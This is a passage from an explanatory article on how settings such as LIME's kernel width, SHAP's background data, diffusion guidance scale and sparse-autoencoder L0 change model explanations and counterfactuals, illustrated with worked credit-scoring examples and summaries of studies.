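The choice of distance measure doesn't explain the pattern. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers repeated the comparison with the MAD-weighted L1 distance from 2017, a distance scaled by standard deviations, and a distance between the meanings of the two descriptions. Validity was 100 per cent with the plain request every time, and 12 to 13 per cent when the model was asked for the smallest change. (They say they used the house-price task, but the figures for Gower's distance in this comparison match their income results.) The models could handle Gower's distance fairly well. When asked to pick the closest of four inputs, the three reasoning models were right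 at least 98 per cent of the time and the others 58 to 72 per cent, yet the reasoning models had the same trouble with counterfactuals.

The decision boundary was also stable enough to predict. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91 per cent of Llama's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50. The models more likely fail because they don't work out what they themselves would answer. Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to do so in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices. The traces referred instead to the boundary of some outside model. Explicitly telling the model to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. All seven models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

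The model doesn't test its revised input, but a program around it could, by submitting that input in a new conversation and seeing whether the answer changes. A revision from a plain request nearly always gets a different answer from the original input, so the program could also search between the two by repeatedly testing the midpoint. For example, if a revision only enlarges a house from 1,500 to 10,000 square feet, the range contains 17 steps of 500 square feet, and at most five further queries would find two neighbouring sizes with different answers.

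### Guidance and starting time in image counterfactuals

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, edit a photograph so that a classifier changes its decision, for instance from "not smiling" to "smiling". The result should still look like a photograph of the same person. Their method uses a generator trained to turn noise into realistic images, and works as follows:

1. Compress the photograph into a shorter list of numbers, *z*.
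2. Mix it with random noise ε to get *t*ₛ*z* + (1 − *t*ₛ)ε, where *t*ₛ is the starting time. At *t*ₛ = 0.6, the mixture is 60 per cent photograph.
3. Move the mixture towards a clean image in 20 steps. At each step, the generator supplies a direction that makes the image more realistic, and the classifier supplies one that favours the desired class.
4. Add the classifier's direction to the generator's, multiplied by up to *s*, the guidance scale.

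CLEAR also weakens the part of the classifier's direction that opposes the generator's, and caps the total it adds at the length of the generator's step. The guidance scale therefore matters only when the classifier's direction is short. If the generator's step has length 1 and the classifier's direction has length 0.05, scales of 4, 8 and 12 add 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the classifier's direction has length 0.25, all three scales reach the cap and add 1.

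Zeng and colleagues varied one setting at a time on a dataset of celebrity faces. They measured realism with FID, which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a set of real ones.

| Guidance scale | Starting time | Decisions flipped | FID | Changes to other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 93.5% | 2.21 | 1.30 |
| 8 (default) | 0.6 (default) | 99.6% | 2.18 | 1.30 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 99.7% | 5.82 | 3.40 |
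| 8 | 0.4 | 99.9% | 5.42 | 3.27 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 86.4% | 3.40 | 1.42 |

Raising the scale from 4 to 8 flips more decisions without making the images less realistic. Beyond that, almost every decision has already flipped, and stronger guidance mostly damages the image. An earlier start has the same effect, because the mixture then contains more noise and less of the person. The extra change adds hardly any validity, as with a very large margin in a loan search. A late start flips fewer decisions than the default and also gives a worse FID, so the settings don't always trade one quality against another.

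The settings also affect how CLEAR compares with its competitors. At the default scale, CLEAR has the best reported FID on this task, ahead of MaskDiME (2.51), RCSB (3.04) and a version of ACE (3.21). At a scale of 12, it would fall behind all three. Zeng and colleagues used the same scale and starting time on every task, so they are less likely to have tuned these settings to win this comparison. However, they tested sensitivity only on smiles, and they say the test doesn't establish robustness on other datasets.

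### LIME's kernel width

Feature attribution methods score each feature's influence on a prediction. One of the best known is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. A copy at distance *D* has the weight

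exp(−*D*² / 2ν²),

where ν is the kernel width. A narrow kernel makes the line follow the model close to the input, and a wide one makes it follow the model's general trend.

The lender's network that looks only at card spending, from the solver example earlier, shows what this can do. Its score stays at −1 up to £200 a month, rises to 2 at £500, and falls to −3 at £1,000. An applicant spends £400 and has a score of 1. Suppose that the altered copies are £0, £100, £200 and so on up to £1,000, and that a straight line is fitted to the raw amounts:

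| Kernel width | Change in score per extra £100 | Variation that the line explains |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | +0.71 | 72% |
| £200 | +0.24 | 18% |
| £400 | −0.04 | less than 1% |
| no weighting | −0.13 | 9% |

With the same model, applicant and copies, a width of £200 produces the explanation that higher spending helps this applicant, while no weighting produces the explanation that it hurts.

The chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's textbook has a similar one-feature example, in which trying three neighbourhood widths leaves it unclear whether the effect at an input of 1.6 is positive, negative or zero. Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME, and his only advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense. The software's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from.

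*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient's sign can also change in LIME's usual mode, which sorts each feature into four bins and records only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the original. The study ran LIME 100 times at each of a range of widths on a model trained on wine data, and the coefficient of one of the four features plotted changed sign as the width grew. The study calls this worrying but considers the default width satisfactory because it is large enough to avoid the range where coefficients behave erratically.

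Its formulas also show that the width cancels out if the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Each coefficient is then the feature's average contribution in the input's own bin minus its average in the other bins. With enough copies, the width can therefore reverse a coefficient's sign in this mode only if features interact, which they may do in a neural network but not in a linear credit score.

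The number of bins can distort LIME's coefficients even when the model is linear. Suppose a feature runs evenly from −10 to 10, has a weight of 1 in the model, and is slightly above 0 for the input. With four bins, the feature averages 2.5 in the input's bin and about −0.8 across the other three, so LIME's coefficient is about 3.3. With five bins, the input falls in the middle bin, where the feature averages zero. The bins on either side also average zero together, so the coefficient is zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports an experiment with ten features in which changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, found that an unlucky width could also remove an important feature from the explanation.

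*OptiLIME* (2020) finds that widening the kernel makes repeated explanations more consistent, but the linear model then follows the original model less closely. A user who judged a width only by whether a second run gave the same explanation would therefore tend to choose one that was too wide.

### Attribution studies from 2020 and 2026

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, made the first systematic study of how settings affect attributions. They applied seven methods to 1,735 photographs that four image classifiers had all labelled correctly. Each method produces a heatmap marking the parts of a picture that count for or against the label.

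One method slides a grey or black patch across the picture and records on a heatmap how much the classifier's confidence drops. The user has to choose the patch size. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank heatmap because they didn't hide enough of the ball to lower the confidence much. For a ball 19 pixels wide, a large patch marked an area bigger than the ball. Changing the patch size by one pixel altered the heatmaps only slightly, but their accuracy in locating the object varied by about 10 per cent of its average.

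Meaningful Perturbation resembles a counterfactual search because it looks for the smallest blur that brings the classifier's confidence near zero. Its heatmaps depended on the strength of the blur, the random starting point and the number of iterations. The number of iterations mattered most and, by one measure of accuracy, caused 74 times as much variation as the random starting point. Bansal and colleagues warn that someone using the method to compare two classifiers might reach opposite conclusions depending on when the search stopped.

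They also found that average accuracy over a whole dataset hid much of this, because a heatmap for one picture could change a great deal while the average stayed almost constant. A high overall validity can similarly hide one applicant's failed counterfactual. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists sensitivity to settings among its metrics and cites their work.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the same question for credit decisions in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by comparing the model's output with and without each one, averaged over combinations of the others. Since a model can't run with a feature missing, SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's data, called the background. The user chooses how many people to include and how to select them.

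Hwang and colleagues ran each SHAP explanation five times on the same model, each time with a new random background of 100 people, the number used in SHAP's own tutorials. On the Give Me Some Credit data, with a neural network called FT-Transformer, the most important feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. A newer sampling method reduced this to 32.0 per cent. On two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96 per cent of runs.

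Give Me Some Credit has ten features, which make 1,024 combinations, and the program could evaluate all of them. The disagreement there therefore probably comes mostly from the choice of the 100 people in the background. A larger background should reduce it but would take longer to compute, and one set of explanations for 9,000 people already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

The amount of instability a researcher finds also depends on the measure. Hwang and colleagues found that almost no pair of runs exceeded their threshold for notable disagreement when they compared the sizes of the contributions, but up to 49 per cent of pairs did when they compared the top three features on Give Me Some Credit with random backgrounds. Applicants usually see a ranked list of reasons rather than the numbers, and a small shift in the numbers can reorder features with similar contributions.

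### The sparsity setting in sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers believe that the activations are a sum of many directions, each standing for a concept such as "country" or "noun". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to recover these directions. It converts the activations into "latents", only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the activations from them. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept.

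L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Some SAEs let the user set it directly. Others are trained with a loss much like the one from 2017, the squared reconstruction error plus a weight λ times a penalty on active latents. Raising λ lowers L0.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that a wrong value produces wrong features. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a matter of preference, because fewer latents give a simpler description and more give a better reconstruction.

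For example, suppose all the texts in a set are in French and half are also poetry, and that "French" and "poetry" each add 1 in their own direction. If only one latent can be active per text, an SAE with one latent for each concept has to leave out one of the two concepts in a French poem, which gives a squared error of 1. An SAE whose latents are "French" and "French plus poetry" reconstructs every text perfectly. Training therefore favours the second SAE, whose poetry latent also includes French.

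Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations made from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with L0 set to 11 recovered all 50 correctly. With L0 at 5, every latent mixed several features, and with L0 at 18, some latents did. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE still had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than one built from the true features (4.88). They prove that when L0 is below the correct value, gradient descent moves the SAE away from the true features even if it starts with them.

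The order in which a user tries values matters too. When L0 started at 20 and was lowered to 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features. When L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11, many features stayed wrong.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed an indirect sign of the correct L0. In the artificial data, the latents' directions overlapped least at the correct L0, because latents that mix features have some of those features in common. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best near 200 on a benchmark of over 100 tasks that tests how well a few latents predict a label. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would mean that their latents mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that the overlap is better for ruling out an L0 that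 is much too low than for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed active too often and others too rarely, so one L0 may not suit them all.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that the effect of λ on L0 is nonlinear and differs between models, and adds a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a chosen target. The user still has to know which target to choose. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) casts some doubt on whether there is a single best value. It uses SAE latents to adjust estimates of causal effects for differences between texts, and compares 8, 16, 32 and 64 active latents. Fewer latents generally gave more accurate estimates, but with more latents the stated range of uncertainty contained the true effect more often. This doesn't refute Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, because they ask which setting recovers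 the true features, not which is most useful for a later calculation. But a researcher who wants to choose L0 by usefulness first has to decide what the SAE is for.

### What a single query can check

Running the model being explained once is enough to check whether a counterfactual is valid, regardless of whether it came from a gradient search, a solver, an image generator or a language model. A bad λ or a badly worded request can therefore do little harm if someone does this check.

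The check covers only validity. Mayne and colleagues could measure excess distance only because their tasks had so few possible inputs. For Zeng and colleagues' images, FID is computed over a whole set, so it doesn't show whether any single image is realistic.

Attributions are harder to check because a statement such as "income contributed −1.0" does not specify an input and an output to compare. Bansal and colleagues noted that there was no common dataset of correct attributions to test against, so they used substitutes, such as whether the heatmap covered the main object, or how quickly the classifier's confidence fell as they erased the highest-scoring pixels. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct heatmap would score badly on the first measure.

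Some partial checks exist. LIME reports how well its line fits, which would warn the user in the card-spending example, where the line explains 72 per cent of the variation at a width of £100 and almost none at £400. But if a score fell steadily with spending, apart from a short rise near the applicant, the lines from a narrow and a wide kernel could both fit well and have slopes of opposite sign. For SHAP, a program can compute the exact contributions when there are few features and a fixed background, which reveals any error in the approximation but not whether the background was the right one.

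*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) concerns methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Researchers can test these attributions against what happens when the training data change, but the study needed 50 retrained models for each experiment. A lender or a hospital is unlikely to retrain that many models every time it changes a setting.

SAEs lack even that kind of test outside artificial data, and the quantity that training minimises can be lower for an incorrect SAE than for a correct one. A researcher who compared the two SAEs with an L0 of 5 by their reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one.

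The difference is partly in the wording. One query can test the claim "Spending £100 more would raise this applicant's score", which is true because the score goes from 1 to 2. An attribution rewritten in this form describes a specific change, so the user must state the size of that change. In LIME, the kernel width determines the size instead.

### When both explanations are true

Some of this sensitivity is arguably harmless. The score is 1 if the applicant spends £100 more, but −2 if they spend £500 more. Higher spending helps over a short range and hurts over a long one, so the narrow and wide kernels describe two real properties of the same model, and reporting a single sign would leave one of them out.

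SHAP explanations can also depend on a setting, the background data. For a linear score, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the background average. The lender whose score is (*x* − 45)/10, with income *x* in thousands of pounds, refuses an applicant who earns £40,000. If the background is all applicants, who earn £35,000 on average, income contributes +0.5. If the background is only those who got loans, who earn £50,000 on average, income contributes −1.0. Someone who wants to know why the lender refused needs the second comparison, which shows that the applicant earns less than the average borrower.

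Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, explicitly compares the input with a chosen baseline. It adds up the model's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and for this linear score it gives the same +0.5 and −1.0. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says an explicit baseline may be an advantage because it makes clear which question the explanation answers. The paper also warns that the average of all inputs, as a baseline, can be a state that never occurs. *FRInGe* (2026) cites Sturmfels and colleagues' argument that different baselines express different ideas of what it means for a feature to be missing.

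A common response is to average over many baselines, which makes the result depend less on any one of them. For the applicant on £40,000, averaging the two comparisons gives −0.25. This correctly measures how the applicant compares with a mixture of all applicants and successful ones, but nobody is likely to have asked for that third comparison.

Hwang and colleagues accept that a different background can define a different target, and show why stability is then a poor guide. Replacing the random sample with a few weighted cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better, but it also changed the target somewhat. On Give Me Some Credit, with a decision tree, the top three features from the cluster centres differed notably from those for the full background in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent for random samples.

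This defence doesn't cover settings such as the random seed or the number of iterations, which don't change the question being asked. Nor does it cover a counterfactual that leaves the decision unchanged, which is false as an explanation of how to change it, whichever distance the user prefers. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives the main reasons as the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run on the same model gives savings, the current account and credit history. Both runs estimated the same contributions, using backgrounds drawn at random from the same data, so at least one list is a poor estimate, and the applicant can't tell which.
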